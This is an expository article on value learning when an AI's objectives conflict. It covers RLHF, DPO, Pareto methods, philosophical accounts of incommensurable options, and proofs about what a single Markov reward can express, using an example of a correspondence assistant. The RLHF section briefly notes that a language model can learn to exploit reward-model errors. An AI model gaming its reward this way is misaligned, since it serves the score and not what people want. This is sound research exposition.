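# Value learning for AI systems when objectives can be incompatible

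## Objectives, trade-offs and incompatibility

Value learning research studies how an AI system can infer what people want from evidence such as their choices, behaviour and ratings. Designers use it because they cannot write most human wants as a formula. One difficulty is that people want many things at once. For example, someone who lets an AI assistant handle her correspondence wants both useful replies and privacy, and sometimes the assistant cannot fully provide both. Usefulness and privacy are both objectives, meaning things that people intend a system to achieve or respect. Objectives are incompatible when no available course of action fully meets all of them.

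Whether a machine can learn to handle incompatible objectives depends partly on how it learns and partly on the kind of incompatibility.

### How a system learns what people want

A policy is a rule for what a system does in each situation. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on training language models, gives the simple example of a thermostat. The situation is the room's temperature, the possible actions are turning the heater on or off, and one sensible policy is to heat whenever the room is below 70°F. A policy can also involve chance, assigning a probability to each action. Language models have this kind of policy, since they assign probabilities to the possible replies to any text a user types.

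In reinforcement learning, a reward function assigns a number to each step or answer, and training adjusts the policy to increase the total. In Lambert's example, the thermostat receives 1 point whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 points otherwise. It switches the heater at random at first, but through trial and error, behaviour that brings in more points becomes more frequent. This reward function leaves out the cost of fuel, so a policy that wastes fuel can score as well as one that doesn't.

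Nobody can write down a reward function for a good letter of condolence. Reward learning therefore works backwards: it starts from people's choices, behaviour or ratings and infers a reward function that would account for them. For language models the usual evidence is a comparison, in which a person reads two answers to the same request and picks the better one. A statistical formula, the Bradley–Terry model, connects the picks to numbers. It supposes that each answer has a score r, and that the probability of a person's picking answer 1 over answer 2 is

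1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)).

Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of two points about 88%. Only the difference matters, so adding a hundred points to every score would not change the probabilities. A reward model is a network trained on a large collection of such picks to produce scores that fit them.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to score well on a reward model of this kind. Lambert describes the recipe that OpenAI established with InstructGPT in 2022. The developers first used roughly 10,000 examples to teach a language model to answer requests, since without this training it would just continue the text it received. They then fitted a reward model to human comparisons on some 33,000 prompts. Finally, the language model wrote answers to about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored them, and reinforcement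 learning made high-scoring answers more likely. RLHF usually includes a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, because the reward model only approximates what people want and the language model can learn to exploit its errors. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that good comparisons are slow and expensive to collect on a large scale.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy directly on people's comparisons of answers, without a separate reward model. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes RLHF as two stages, reward modelling and then policy optimisation. DPO skips the first stage and trains the policy to widen the gap in probability between the answer that people chose and the one they rejected. Lambert explains that DPO still has an implied reward, which is in effect the logarithm of the factor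 by which training changes an answer's probability, multiplied by a constant. This reward is positive if training doubles the probability of a reply and negative if training halves it. Lambert reports that DPO has performed slightly worse than reinforcement learning in several comparisons, but that developers still use it widely because it is simple. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) covers other methods that also bypass reward learning.

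In their standard forms, both RLHF and DPO attach one number to each answer. Lambert describes this as compressing, at best, a landscape of many dimensions into a single scale. How much the compression matters depends on which of at least four things people mean when they say that two objectives conflict.

### Four meanings of conflict

Some wants contradict each other logically. For example, a man may want his sister to know about his illness and also want her not to know. No action can satisfy both, and no change in his circumstances would help, because one want is the denial of the other.

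Chhogyal, Nayak and colleagues (2019), in *On Conforming and Conflicting Values*, define a formal notion close to this. They call two values inherently conflicting if every action, in every state of the world, either promotes one and damages the other or leaves both untouched. They call a set of values inconsistent if it contains such a pair, and their examples include the pro-life and pro-choice positions on abortion. Because the definition concerns the effects of actions, it depends on which actions and states are included. Two logically consistent wants could count as inherently conflicting when only two actions are possible, but no longer do so once a third becomes available.

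Consistent wants can also be impossible to satisfy together in a particular situation. Chhogyal and colleagues describe a buyer who values both frugality and quality, choosing between a flimsy plastic table at $100 and a sturdy wooden one at $200. Buying the plastic table is frugal but sacrifices quality. If the shop then takes 50% off the wooden table, buying that one satisfies both values, even though the buyer's values haven't changed. Finding a new option can also remove this kind of conflict. For example, an engineer who gives an AI assistant a tool for blacking out names may remove a conflict between usefulness and privacy without changing the reward function.

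Suppose now that the shop also stocks tables at $120, $140, $160 and $180, each a little sturdier than the last. The buyer still cannot have both the lowest price and the sturdiest table, but she can partly satisfy each objective. She faces a trade-off and must decide how much of one objective to give up for more of the other. The price list determines how much extra sturdiness $20 will buy, while her preferences determine how much extra sturdiness would be worth $20 to her. Value learning is about the second rate of exchange, which may be hard to specify. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) cites earlier work for the point that even where a single reward could represent the right behaviour, writing that reward may require knowing the proper trade-offs beforehand.

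There are also options that a person cannot rank. For example, someone has to choose between a job near her ageing parents and a job abroad in the field she trained for. She knows the salaries, the hours and the flights, but she does not think either job is better. She would also deny that they are equally good and that she might as well toss a coin. Philosophers call such options incommensurable, though they disagree about whether any exist. Completeness is the assumption that, of any two options, either one is better or they are equally good. Lambert lists a possible lack of comparability as one way the preferences researchers measure may depart from the theory behind RLHF.

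These meanings overlap in practice. The woman cannot take both jobs, and she might also be trading salary against time with her parents. The kind of conflict still matters, because a better option would solve the table buyer's problem but would not help the man who wants his sister both to know and not to know.

### Disagreement and ignorance

Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish conflict between people from conflict among several values. When two colleagues share an office and one wants the window open while the other wants it shut, each has a clear and consistent want, and the conflict is only between them. A system that has to serve several people can have a separate reward for each person, just as one that has to balance personal freedom, economic benefit and environmental impact can have a separate reward for each value. The mathematics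 is much the same, since both use a list of rewards instead of a single one, so the two problems are easy to confuse.

Conflicts between people and conflicts between one person's objectives call for different answers, however. A compromise between people raises questions of fairness, such as whether to give extra weight to whoever is worst off, that do not arise in the same way when one buyer weighs price against quality. Vamplew and colleagues sketch a system that would address both problems. Each person would weigh the objectives in their own way, and a further rule would combine the results across people. They knew of no existing system that did this.

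Not knowing what someone wants is also different from incompatibility. A host who does not know whether a guest eats meat has no conflict to resolve and can simply ask. Asking the buyer of the table what she wants would not help in the same way, because the shop would still not have a table that is both cheap and sturdy. These cases are harder to tell apart in the data. If ten people compare two answers and split five to five, they may disagree with one another, each of them may be torn, or some may have been careless. Lambert warns that the low accuracy found across respondents in RLHF data may mask differences in context between users, and that a reward model can average over these differences without resolving them.

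### Four policies for one assistant

Multi-objective reinforcement learning keeps a separate reward for each objective, so each policy has a list of scores. Vamplew and colleagues point out that these lists only partially rank the policies. To get a complete ranking, researchers usually add a utility function, which turns each list into one number. The simplest is a weighted sum, which is easy to use but may not capture the behaviour people intended. Most work in the field deals with only two to four objectives, and two are enough to show the structure of the problem.

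In this example, an assistant handles one woman's correspondence. She wants its replies to be useful and to leave out her private affairs. She knows what she wants, and because both objectives are hers, there is no disagreement between people. The assistant can follow one of four policies. Their scores are invented and run from 0 to 10, where higher is better.

| Policy | What the assistant does | Usefulness | Privacy |
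|---|---|---|---|
| A | Draws on everything in her files, including medical and bank records | 10 | 0 |
| B | Draws on her calendar and address book only | 4 | 4 |
| C | Opens none of her files and writes generic replies | 0 | 10 |
| D | Draws on the same material as B, but copies out whole calendar entries where naming a free hour would do | 3 | 3 |

Policy B scores 4 on both usefulness and privacy, while policy D scores 3 on both. As long as the woman wants more of both, she has no reason to accept D when B is available, and she can conclude this without deciding how much each objective matters to her.

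No such argument rules out A, B or C. An option is Pareto-optimal when no alternative does better on one objective without doing worse on another. A, B and C are Pareto-optimal, and D is not. B, C and D all offer more privacy than A, but each is less useful. Every policy more useful than C is less private. Only A is more useful than B, but switching to it loses all 4 points of privacy, and only C is more private than B, but switching to it loses all 4 points of usefulness.

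### What each kind of evidence can contribute

Researchers have studied incompatible objectives with very different methods, and a result from one method can seldom replace a result from another. For example, if the woman cannot rank A against C, a philosophical argument may show whether her ranking has a gap she ought to fill or whether there is nothing to fill, but it cannot show how many people are in her position.

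A proof starts from stated assumptions about preferences and establishes whether any reward function of a given form can reproduce those preferences. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022), for instance, counts a reward as matching a designer's preferences when it ranks every two policies as the designer would. Such a theorem covers every system that meets its assumptions, however large or capable. It does not establish whether real people's preferences meet those assumptions, or whether training would ever find the right reward.

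In a simulation, the researcher specifies the preferences and so can check exactly what a system has learned about them, but those preferences are only as complicated as the researcher made them. Training experiments compare procedures on real language models. They can test whether training on usefulness and privacy in the same stage (joint training) gives different results from training on one after the other in separate stages (sequential training). Their results apply primarily to the models, data and scoring methods used.

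Tests of finished models examine the systems closest to those people use, and they show how a model responds when a request puts two objectives in conflict. They provide weaker evidence about why it responds that way. Lambert notes that the developers of the most complex models have not released full details of their training, so outsiders cannot trace a behaviour to the stage that produced it.

Experiments with people can test the other methods' assumptions that adults and children notice when two wants conflict, trade one against the other at a steady rate, and can rank every pair of options. Such experiments cannot settle how an assistant ought to choose on someone's behalf, because people may not choose the way they think they should.

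## Philosophical arguments about options that cannot be ranked

The woman with the correspondence assistant may find that she cannot rank policy A, which is as useful as possible and gives her no privacy, against policy C, which does the opposite. She may not know which is better for her, or there may be no answer. The difference matters to whoever builds the assistant, because a reward function that gives each policy one number implies that every pair of policies can be ranked.

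Philosophers often discuss the problem through a case from Jean-Paul Sartre. A student had to choose between joining the Free French forces to fight the Nazis and staying at home to look after his mother. In *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025), Kangyu Wang supposes that the student could predict exactly how much he would contribute to the war and how much better off his mother would be if he stayed. Wang thinks the choice would still be hard, because the difficulty is in weighing the two against each other.

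### Options and objectives

Arguments that some options cannot be ranked often begin with Isaiah Berlin's value pluralism. *The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) presents this as the view that liberty, equality, justice and mercy have no common measure, and that better information would not supply one. Some conflicts between them therefore cannot be resolved without sacrificing something important.

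That is a claim about objectives. Whether a person can rank two options is a separate matter, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, pluralism alone does not entail that any options are incommensurable. Goodman (2021), in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, gives an easy case. There may be no unit for the enjoyment people get from watching television or falling in love, but few would struggle to choose between them. (Goodman does call such things "incommensurable", but means only that they lack a common unit.)

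Wang makes a similar point with fruit. One shopper might be indifferent between a bag of 3 apples and 4 oranges and a bag of 1 apple and 7 oranges, while another might be unable to rank the two bags. Apples differ from oranges in the same way for both shoppers, so the shoppers differ only in their preferences between the bags. Likewise, the woman might easily rank A against C even though usefulness and privacy are very different goods.

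### The small-improvement test

To show that two options are incommensurable, philosophers mainly need to rule out that they are equally good. Joseph Raz gives the example of a person choosing between a successful career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better, but if they were equally good, a slightly improved legal career would be better than the musical one, which seems wrong.

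Applied to the assistant, the argument has four steps:

1. For the woman, A is neither better nor worse than C.
2. A slightly improved version of A is better than A. Say that its usefulness rises from 10 to 10.5 and its privacy stays at 0.
3. The improved version is still not better than C.
4. If A and C were equally good, anything better than A would also be better than C. The improved version is better than A but not better than C, so A and C are not equally good.

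Ties behave differently. Two ten-pound notes are equally good, and adding a penny to one of them makes it the better choice.

The reasoning is hard to fault if "better" works as step 4 assumes. Most of the disagreement is about whether the judgements in steps 1 and 3 are correct, and what follows if they are.

### Four readings of the result

The simplest rival explanation is that the two careers have a true ranking but the person cannot find it. This explanation needs no unusual relation between options, and it fits the fact that people are often unsure how a career will turn out or how much they would enjoy it. The philosopher Ruth Chang, whose arguments Goodman reconstructs, replies with a choice in which the person knows nearly everything relevant. Someone tastes an apple pie and a lemon sorbet, and all that matters is which tastes better to her. She may find neither tastier, and that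 may still be so after whipped cream has improved the pie.

Chang's reply assumes that people are reliable judges of their own tastes, which is plausible for large differences but less so for small ones. A diner can be sure that cream improves the pie but still misjudge whether the pie now gives her slightly more pleasure than the sorbet. So the example weakens the appeal to ignorance but doesn't refute it. Wang calls the ignorance view a minority position and sets it aside without arguing against it.

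A second explanation is that "better" is vague. Some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and counting their hairs would not settle it. In the same way, it might be neither true nor false that the legal career is better than the musical one. This account is attractive because everyone already accepts that words are vague, so if vagueness can explain hard choices, there is no need for incommensurability as well. Its defenders also point out that the small-improvement test does not exclude it, since a person who hesitates at steps 1 and 3 may be reacting to borderline cases of "better". John Broome has gone further and argued that vagueness and incommensurability cannot coexist, but his argument depends on a controversial principle about comparisons, to which several philosophers have published counterexamples.

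Others have argued that the grammar of comparison rules out incommensurability because, for any comparative, one of any two things must be at least as tall, clever or good as the other. Hájek and Rabinowicz (2021), in *Degrees of commensurability and the repugnant conclusion*, answer with an imaginary society where people "stand higher than" their descendants and have equal standing only if they share the same ancestors. Two unrelated people in this society have no ranking relative to each other, and this is not due to vagueness. The example shows that a clear comparative can leave some pairs unranked, but not that "better" does so.

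On both remaining readings, A and C are incommensurable, but the readings differ on what that means. On one, A and C are incomparable, meaning that no positive relation holds between them. The best argument for this reading is that "better", "worse" and "equal" seem to cover every possibility, just as one parcel must be heavier than another, lighter, or the same weight. If none of the three holds, there seems to be no other way to compare A and C.

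Chang holds instead that there is a fourth relation, which she calls being "on a par". She compares the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. Neither seems more creative, and their fields are so different that it would be odd to call them exactly equal. She then imagines a series of sculptors that starts with Michelangelo, each slightly less creative than the one before, and ends with one who is clearly less creative than Mozart. Mozart is comparable with that last sculptor. She assumes that one small step along the series cannot turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one. Working back up the series, she concludes that Mozart is comparable with Michelangelo too.

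Critics have objected that the premise resembles the one behind the ancient puzzle of the heap, in which removing one grain never turns a heap into something else, yet removing enough of them does. But Chang also argues that people facing a hard choice sometimes reasonably conclude that they have most reason to take one of the options, which would be hard to explain if the options could not be compared at all.

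### Choosing without a ranking

These readings lead to different advice. If a choice is rational only when the chosen option is at least as good as every other, nobody can rationally choose between A and C. Amartya Sen proposed a weaker requirement, that the chosen option should not be worse than any other. Both A and C meet this requirement, so the woman may pick either.

This permission can leave her worse off. Suppose she has the improved version of A. She may swap it for C, since C is not worse. Later she may swap C for the original A, since A is not worse than C. After two permissible choices, she has something worse than what she started with. Broome answers that in choosing C over the improved A she also turned down the original A, and can only go back to it by repudiating her earlier choice. Chang answers that when reasons don't settle a choice, a person can commit herself to one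 option, and the commitment gives her a new reason to stay with it. On both accounts, the woman needs more than her ranking of the options, such as a memory of what she turned down or an ability to commit herself.

### Wang's two problems for AI agents

Wang argues that current AI agents face two problems when options cannot be ranked. One, the identification problem, is that agents cannot tell a hard choice from a choice between equally good options. Designers who give an agent several objectives generally use either a weighted sum or a Pareto method, and Wang argues that both fail.

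With a weight of 0.5 on each objective, A and C both score 5, and the agent treats them as equal. Raising A's usefulness to 10.5 lifts its score to 5.25 and breaks the tie, whereas the same improvement does not settle the choice for the woman. Any other weight makes A or C better outright, so no weight leaves the pair unranked. Wang gives the practical example of self-driving cars, whose planning software typically combines safety, comfort, progress and energy use into a single score. Engineers tune the weights in test scenarios, and nobody claims the result is a considered ethical judgement.

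A Pareto method keeps every Pareto-optimal option, including A and C. But it would also keep both options when the woman is indifferent between them, and when one is obviously preferable. Wang's extreme example is a choice between preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake. Having the cake is Pareto-optimal because the other option includes no cake.

Pareto methods can still help by narrowing the options. Wang describes a study in which researchers simulated hundreds of rules for sharing donated livers across the United States. Wider sharing reduced regional differences in access but increased transport. The researchers discarded every rule that another rule beat on all counts and left the choice among the rest to policymakers. The policymakers make the hard choice when they settle on a rule, which then ranks the patients automatically whenever a liver arrives.

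Language models complicate the argument because they can readily describe the student's choice as hard and explain why. Wang replies that a model doing this is predicting what a decision-maker would say, not choosing between real options. That reply is less persuasive when a language model runs the woman's assistant and sends the letters itself, because her privacy then depends on what the model does. Wang also argues, without relying on this distinction, that an even spread of a model's probabilities across the options would not show that the choice is hard, since the options could equally be as good as each other or the model could be uncertain.

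Wang gives three reasons why failing to identify hard choices matters. The first is that a panel of ethicists could agree on every relevant value and all be certain that no exact set of weights is correct. An agent that applies exact weights would then depart from the considered view of everyone on the panel. This is probably the strongest reason, since it does not depend on disagreement or ignorance.

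Wang's second reason concerns training data. Someone who picks Lisbon over Barcelona for a holiday may prefer Lisbon, may have picked at random, or may have found the choice hard and then talked herself into a preference. Her recorded choice is the same in each case. The usual comparison data have this problem because people must pick one of the options. The third reason is that people may distrust an agent that never finds anything hard, as they would distrust the student if he had found his choice easy. This reason seems weaker because, as Wang concedes, people have long let ordinary software make decisions for them without requiring it to recognise hard choices.

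The resolution problem would remain even if an agent could identify hard choices. Any agent can pick an option, for example by generating a random number, but resolving a hard choice, in Wang's sense, means forming a preference by deliberating, without learning anything new about the options. The student might rethink what he cares about and come to prefer fighting, and in doing so change who he is. Wang argues that no known AI system can revise its objectives in this way. Some systems do modify their own reward functions, but under higher-level rules that people wrote for their own purposes. Wang presents this as a reading of current technology and does not claim to prove it.

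It is also unclear whether anyone should want an assistant to have this ability. An assistant could resolve the conflict between usefulness and privacy by deciding to care less about privacy, but the privacy belongs to the woman. Wang similarly worries that objectives that change are harder to keep aligned and to interpret, and that some trade-offs should perhaps be left to people even if a machine could make them.

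### Handing hard choices to people

Goodman and Chang both conclude that people should make the hard choices. Goodman argues that machine learning needs an objective that reduces everything to one number, and that options on a par cannot be represented by numbers on one scale. Goodman also argues that learning a person's reward function from her behaviour does not help, because she may have no settled preference until she chooses. According to Wang, Chang proposes that a machine facing a hard choice should stop and wait for a person to decide.

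Goodman's main example is a hiring algorithm that must treat men and women fairly. Kleinberg and colleagues showed that three plausible mathematical conditions for fairness are generally incompatible. Goodman infers that the definitions of fairness are on a par, and that only people can commit themselves to one. This does not follow, because one condition could be more important than the others even if an algorithm cannot generally meet all three. To show that they are on a par, Goodman would need something like the small-improvement test, applied to particular algorithms. The proof does not give designers a good reason to leave the choice of definition to people, though they may have other good reasons to do so.

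Wang objects that neither Goodman nor Chang deals with language models, though Wang acknowledges that Goodman wrote before ChatGPT. Wang also objects that Chang defines hard choices by the reasons a person responds to, because Wang denies that any current AI responds to reasons. Wang's most practical objection is about time, since a car that handed every hard choice about risk to its driver would defeat the purpose of automation and could be dangerous.

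This last objection has little force against the correspondence assistant, because most letters can wait an hour. Wang accepts that how often and how quickly an agent has to choose matters. But even with plenty of time, an assistant can only hand over the hard choices if it can tell them from the easy ones, so Chang's proposal needs a solution to the identification problem.

### An ensemble of weights

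Wang sketches a solution based on Hájek and Rabinowicz's account of incommensurability. They suppose that there are often several permissible ways to weigh the relevant considerations, each of which produces a complete ranking of the options. One option is better than another if it is higher in every permissible ranking, and two options are equally good if they tie in every one. If the permissible rankings differ on how two options compare, the options are incommensurable. Hájek and Rabinowicz compare the rankings to members of a jury, and suggest that a person who feels torn is a little like a jury that cannot agree.

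Wang's agent would contain several reward models that weight the objectives differently. It would count one option as better only if every model scored it higher, and would treat the choice as hard if the models ranked the options differently. Suppose any weight on usefulness from 0.4 to 0.6 is permissible for the woman, with the rest on privacy. The table gives the scores at three of these weights.

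| Option | Usefulness, privacy | Weight 0.4 | Weight 0.5 | Weight 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 0 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| A, slightly improved | 10.5, 0 | 4.2 | 5.25 | 6.3 |
| A, vastly improved | 100, 0 | 40 | 50 | 60 |
| C | 0, 10 | 6 | 5 | 4 |

At a usefulness weight of 0.4, C beats A by 6 to 4, and at 0.6 the result is reversed. Because the models rank A and C differently, the agent reports a hard choice. The rankings still differ after the slight improvement, as the small-improvement test requires. A's usefulness would have to exceed 15 before every model ranked it above C. At 100, all the models choose A, but a Pareto method could not rank it above C, because C still offers more privacy.

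In theory, the proposal therefore does what neither a single weighted sum nor a Pareto method can. Wang did not build or test it, and expects it to be slower and more expensive than a single model.

Even in theory, the ensemble cannot represent a woman who is truly indifferent between a policy scoring 6 and 4 and one scoring 4 and 6. It would classify that choice as hard, because two options tie at every weight from 0.4 to 0.6 only if they have the same usefulness score and the same privacy score. Someone torn between the two extremes might well want the compromise policy B, but the ensemble would never rank it first, because B scores 4 at every weight and either A or C always scores at least 5.

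A strict rule of unanimity also discards information. If A's usefulness rose to 14, it would beat C in 19 of 21 models with weights spaced evenly from 0.4 to 0.6. Hájek and Rabinowicz would call A "almost better" than C if that majority were large enough. However, they show that a series of steps, each almost an improvement, can end in something worse, so acting on large majorities can leave the agent worse off. Their smallest example has three rankings of four options, from best to worst: (3, 2, 1, 4), (2, 1, 4, 3) and (1, 4, 3, 2). Each step from 1 to 2 to 3 to 4 is an improvement in two of the three rankings, but all three put 1 above 4. This can happen with weighted sums of three objectives, but not with only two.

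Hájek and Rabinowicz developed their account to deal with a puzzle about the value of very large populations. In *Incommensurability, the sequence argument, and the Pareto principle*, Arrhenius and Stefánsson (2024) call the account a step forward that may help with many paradoxes, but argue that it avoids the population puzzle only with serious drawbacks.

The more serious difficulty for an AI agent is that its developers may not know the correct weights. Suppose that the woman does have an exact weight for usefulness, 0.55, but the developers know only that it lies between 0.4 and 0.6. They would build the same set of models, and the models would disagree about A and C in the same way. Yet A is better for her, scoring 5.5 to C's 4.5. Wang distinguishes the ensemble from robust optimisation, an established method for making decisions when the correct weights are unknown, partly because designers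 who use an ensemble assume that there are no correct weights. The disagreement between the models gives them no evidence that this assumption is true. Vagueness raises the same problem, since Hájek and Rabinowicz acknowledge that a defender of the vagueness view could treat their rankings as different ways of making "better" precise.

Asking the woman more questions might help show whether she has an exact weight that the developers do not know or has no exact weight. If she has one, careful questioning should gradually narrow the range. A range that stays wide therefore makes the developers' ignorance a less likely explanation, but does not rule it out, since careless or inconsistent answers would also keep the range wide. The assistant should find out more about what she already wants if she has an exact weight, and ask her to decide if she does not.

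### Pluralism and fixed specifications

Spizzirri draws a much broader conclusion from pluralism, arguing that if Berlin is right, "no consistent utility function can represent human values completely". This is one of three arguments in *The Specification Trap* against relying on any fixed formal statement of values, whether a reward function or a list of written principles. The others are that facts about what people choose cannot establish what they ought to choose, and that an AI system changes the world for which its designers wrote the specification.

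Spizzirri's argument from pluralism depends on the further claim that some options are incommensurable. A utility function ranks options, and every option can still be ranked when the values involved have no common measure, as with television and falling in love. The further claim is plausible, and if it is true, no single utility function can represent those options correctly. But pluralism does not rule out a fixed specification of values, because a utility function is only one kind. The set of weights from 0.4 to 0.6 is another, which can be written on one line, never changes, and leaves A and C unranked.

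Spizzirri concedes much of this, accepting that a system can represent plural values by keeping a set of Pareto-optimal options, and later denies claiming that formal representation is impossible. The supposed problem arises when the system has to act, because it must then apply a hidden weighting, choose arbitrarily, or ask a person. In Spizzirri's view, a hidden weighting brings back the common measure, choosing arbitrarily means giving up on alignment, and asking a person every time is impractical.

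The objection to arbitrary choice is the weakest of these. If A and C are both consistent with the woman's values, an assistant that picks A at random has not acted against them, and by Sen's standard it has chosen rationally. A coin toss seems inappropriate when the stakes are as high as they were for Sartre's student, but such choices may be rare enough that the assistant can ask about each one. An instruction to pick freely in small matters and ask about large ones is still a fixed specification, though someone would have to say which matters are large.

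A better argument for revising specifications comes from Chang's idea of commitment. Once the woman has committed to privacy, she has a reason that she did not have when the developers recorded her weights, and an assistant that still treats A and C as equally open to her is out of date. But this argument relies only on her having changed, so it would apply just as well to someone who had only one value and changed her mind about it. Spizzirri proposes an alternative, an "open" system whose values and concepts keep developing through its dealings with people. Spizzirri acknowledges that this system too would have to act before anyone had found a common measure, and describes it as a way of living with pluralism.

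## Proofs about what a single reward can express

Wang uses an ensemble of reward functions because, in Wang's view, no single one can represent a hard choice. Since 2019, several research groups have tried to prove in general which preferences a single reward can reproduce.

### The reward hypothesis and its axioms

In 2004 Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, proposed the reward hypothesis, which holds that all goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected total of a single numerical reward that an agent receives over time. The expected total is the average over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probability.

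In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling and colleagues worked out exactly what preferences must be like for the hypothesis to hold. They consider preferences between histories, which are records of everything a system observed and did, and between gambles whose outcomes are histories. Their theorem has five axioms, and the first four come from the theory of rational choice that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s:

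1. Completeness: of any two gambles, either one is better or they are equally good.
2. Transitivity: if X is at least as good as Y, and Y is at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.
3. Independence: if X is better than Y, then a coin toss between X and Z is better than the same toss between Y and Z.
4. Continuity: if Y falls between X and Z, then some gamble between X and Z is exactly as good as Y.
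5. Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same step in front of both X and Y multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor γ, which lies between 0 and 1 and may depend on the step.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that preferences satisfy their four axioms exactly when there is a utility function u that gives each history a number, and the better of two gambles is always the one with the higher expected number. The axiom about time allows a system to build up this number step by step:

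u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t) · u(h)

Here t is one step, h is the history that follows it, and r is the reward function. Researchers call such a reward Markov because it depends only on the step itself. Bowling and colleagues proved that a Markov reward can reproduce someone's preferences if and only if those preferences satisfy all five axioms.

The completeness axiom rules out incommensurable options. A person who cannot rank policy A against policy C violates it, so no reward function can reproduce their preferences. If they were indifferent between the two, they would satisfy it.

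Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) conclude in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* that anyone who writes down a reward function has ruled out incommensurability, perhaps without noticing. They want researchers to know what they give up by using rewards and to stay open to other ways of describing goals, but not to abandon rewards. One of their examples is a walk on the beach and a breakfast, which seem to have no common unit of value. This example is weaker than their general point because completeness requires only a ranking, and a ranking doesn't need a common unit, as with television and falling in love. Putting the walk and the breakfast on one numerical scale also requires the other von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.

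The axiom about time excludes a different kind of preference. Suppose the woman doesn't mind whether a letter is formal or chatty, as long as it is consistent. She prefers a formal ending after "Dear Sir" and a chatty one after "Hi there". The opening reverses her preference between the endings, but multiplying by γ can only preserve, weaken or remove a preference. A reward that scores each sentence separately therefore cannot express what she wants, though a reward that scores the whole letter can. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) had earlier reached a similar result from the condition that preferences are memoryless, meaning that a shared past never changes which future is better.

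Psychologists have shown that people's choices often violate the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Bowling and colleagues reply that a person's goals are distinct from her behaviour in pursuing them. This distinction may protect the hypothesis as a claim about goals, but it is less useful for reward learning, which can infer people's goals only from their behaviour.

### The dispute over whether reward is enough

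In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton (2021) made a bolder claim than the reward hypothesis. They suggested that maximising reward is enough to produce perception, language, social intelligence and the other abilities that researchers study, without a separate objective for each.

The best argument in "Reward is enough" for using a single numerical reward is that a solution to the general problem also covers special cases, whereas a solution to a specialised problem seldom carries over to others. The paper accepts that researchers often treat problems with several objectives as a special case. It regards a single reward as general enough because such a reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives, trade-offs over time, and attitudes to risk.

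Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) reversed this argument in *Scalar reward is not enough*. A single reward is a list of rewards with one entry, so a method that works for lists also works for single rewards, but not the reverse. They added that weighted sums cannot find some trade-offs, and that no single number can represent a lexicographic priority, in which a lower objective counts only when options tie on the higher one.

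Vamplew and colleagues are right that lists are more general, but an agent also needs a rule for comparing them. If the resulting ranking satisfies all five axioms, a single reward can express it just as well. So this part of the dispute depends on whether sensible rules for combining objectives violate the axioms.

Vamplew and colleagues also argue, without relying on the axioms, that separate rewards are useful even to someone whose preferences fit a weighted sum at every moment. Suppose the woman gives usefulness a weight of 0.7 and privacy 0.3, then reverses the weights after a colleague reads something he shouldn't have. An agent that kept separate totals for usefulness and privacy can immediately calculate that policy A's score has fallen from 7 to 3 and policy C's has risen from 3 to 7. An agent that learned only from the combined reward has to learn again, because it has no record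 of how much of each score came from privacy.

The evidence from biology is less decisive. Evolution selects for reproductive success alone, but it has produced animals with separate drives such as hunger, thirst and pain avoidance. Vamplew and colleagues take this as a sign that intelligence needs several objectives. Silver and colleagues could reply that a single criterion was enough to produce all those drives.

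### Skalse and Abate's theorem

Like Wang's ensemble, a weighted sum never ranks the compromise policy B first, because B scores 4 at every weight and either A or C scores at least 5. On a plot of privacy against usefulness, B lies below the straight line from A to C, and no weighted sum selects a policy below that line. If B scored 6 on both objectives, it would lie above the line, and any weight on usefulness between 0.4 and 0.6 would select it.

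Perhaps a cleverer reward could succeed where weighted sums fail. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, proved that for a large class of rules it could not. They give each objective its own Markov reward, R₁ to Rₖ, and calculate each policy's expected total on each one. A multi-objective rule takes these expected totals and ranks all the policies. A single reward reproduces the rule if it puts every pair of policies in the same order, in the same environment and with the same discount on later rewards. Their Theorem 1 is that if any single Markov reward reproduces the rule, then there are fixed weights for which

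R(s, a) = w₁R₁(s, a) + … + wₖRₖ(s, a)

also reproduces it, where s is the situation and a is the action. To find out whether one reward is enough, it is therefore sufficient to consider weighted sums.

The proof describes each policy by how often it takes each action in each situation, with later occasions counting for less. A policy's expected total on any reward is then the sum of these frequencies, each multiplied by the reward for that action in that situation. Suppose a single reward reproduces the rule. Two policies with the same totals on all the separate objectives must tie under the rule, so they must also have the same total on the single reward. Since all the totals are linear in the frequencies, the single reward's total must be a weighted sum of the separate totals. The technical part of the proof shows that there are enough different policies for this last step to hold.

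Skalse and Abate apply the theorem to four rules. The table shows how each rule would rank the assistant's policies, including an extra one, T. Under T, the assistant tosses a coin once, on the day the woman installs it, and follows either A or C from then on. T has an expected score of 5 for both usefulness and privacy. The threshold in the last two rules is 4.

| Rule | Ranking, best first | When a single reward can reproduce the rule |
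|---|---|---|
| Lexicographic: more privacy is better, and usefulness only breaks ties | C, T, B, D, A | One objective gives all policies the same score, or the two objectives rank all policies identically or in exactly opposite orders |
| Worst-case: a policy is as good as its lower score | T, B, D, then A and C tied | The same objective has the lower score for every policy |
| Threshold-counting: a policy is as good as the number of thresholds it reaches | B and T tied, then A and C tied, then D | All policies reach exactly the same thresholds |
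| Constrained: the most useful policy with enough privacy is best, and policies without enough privacy rank below by privacy | T, B, C, D, A | Every policy has enough privacy, or none exceeds the threshold, or the two objectives rank all policies identically |

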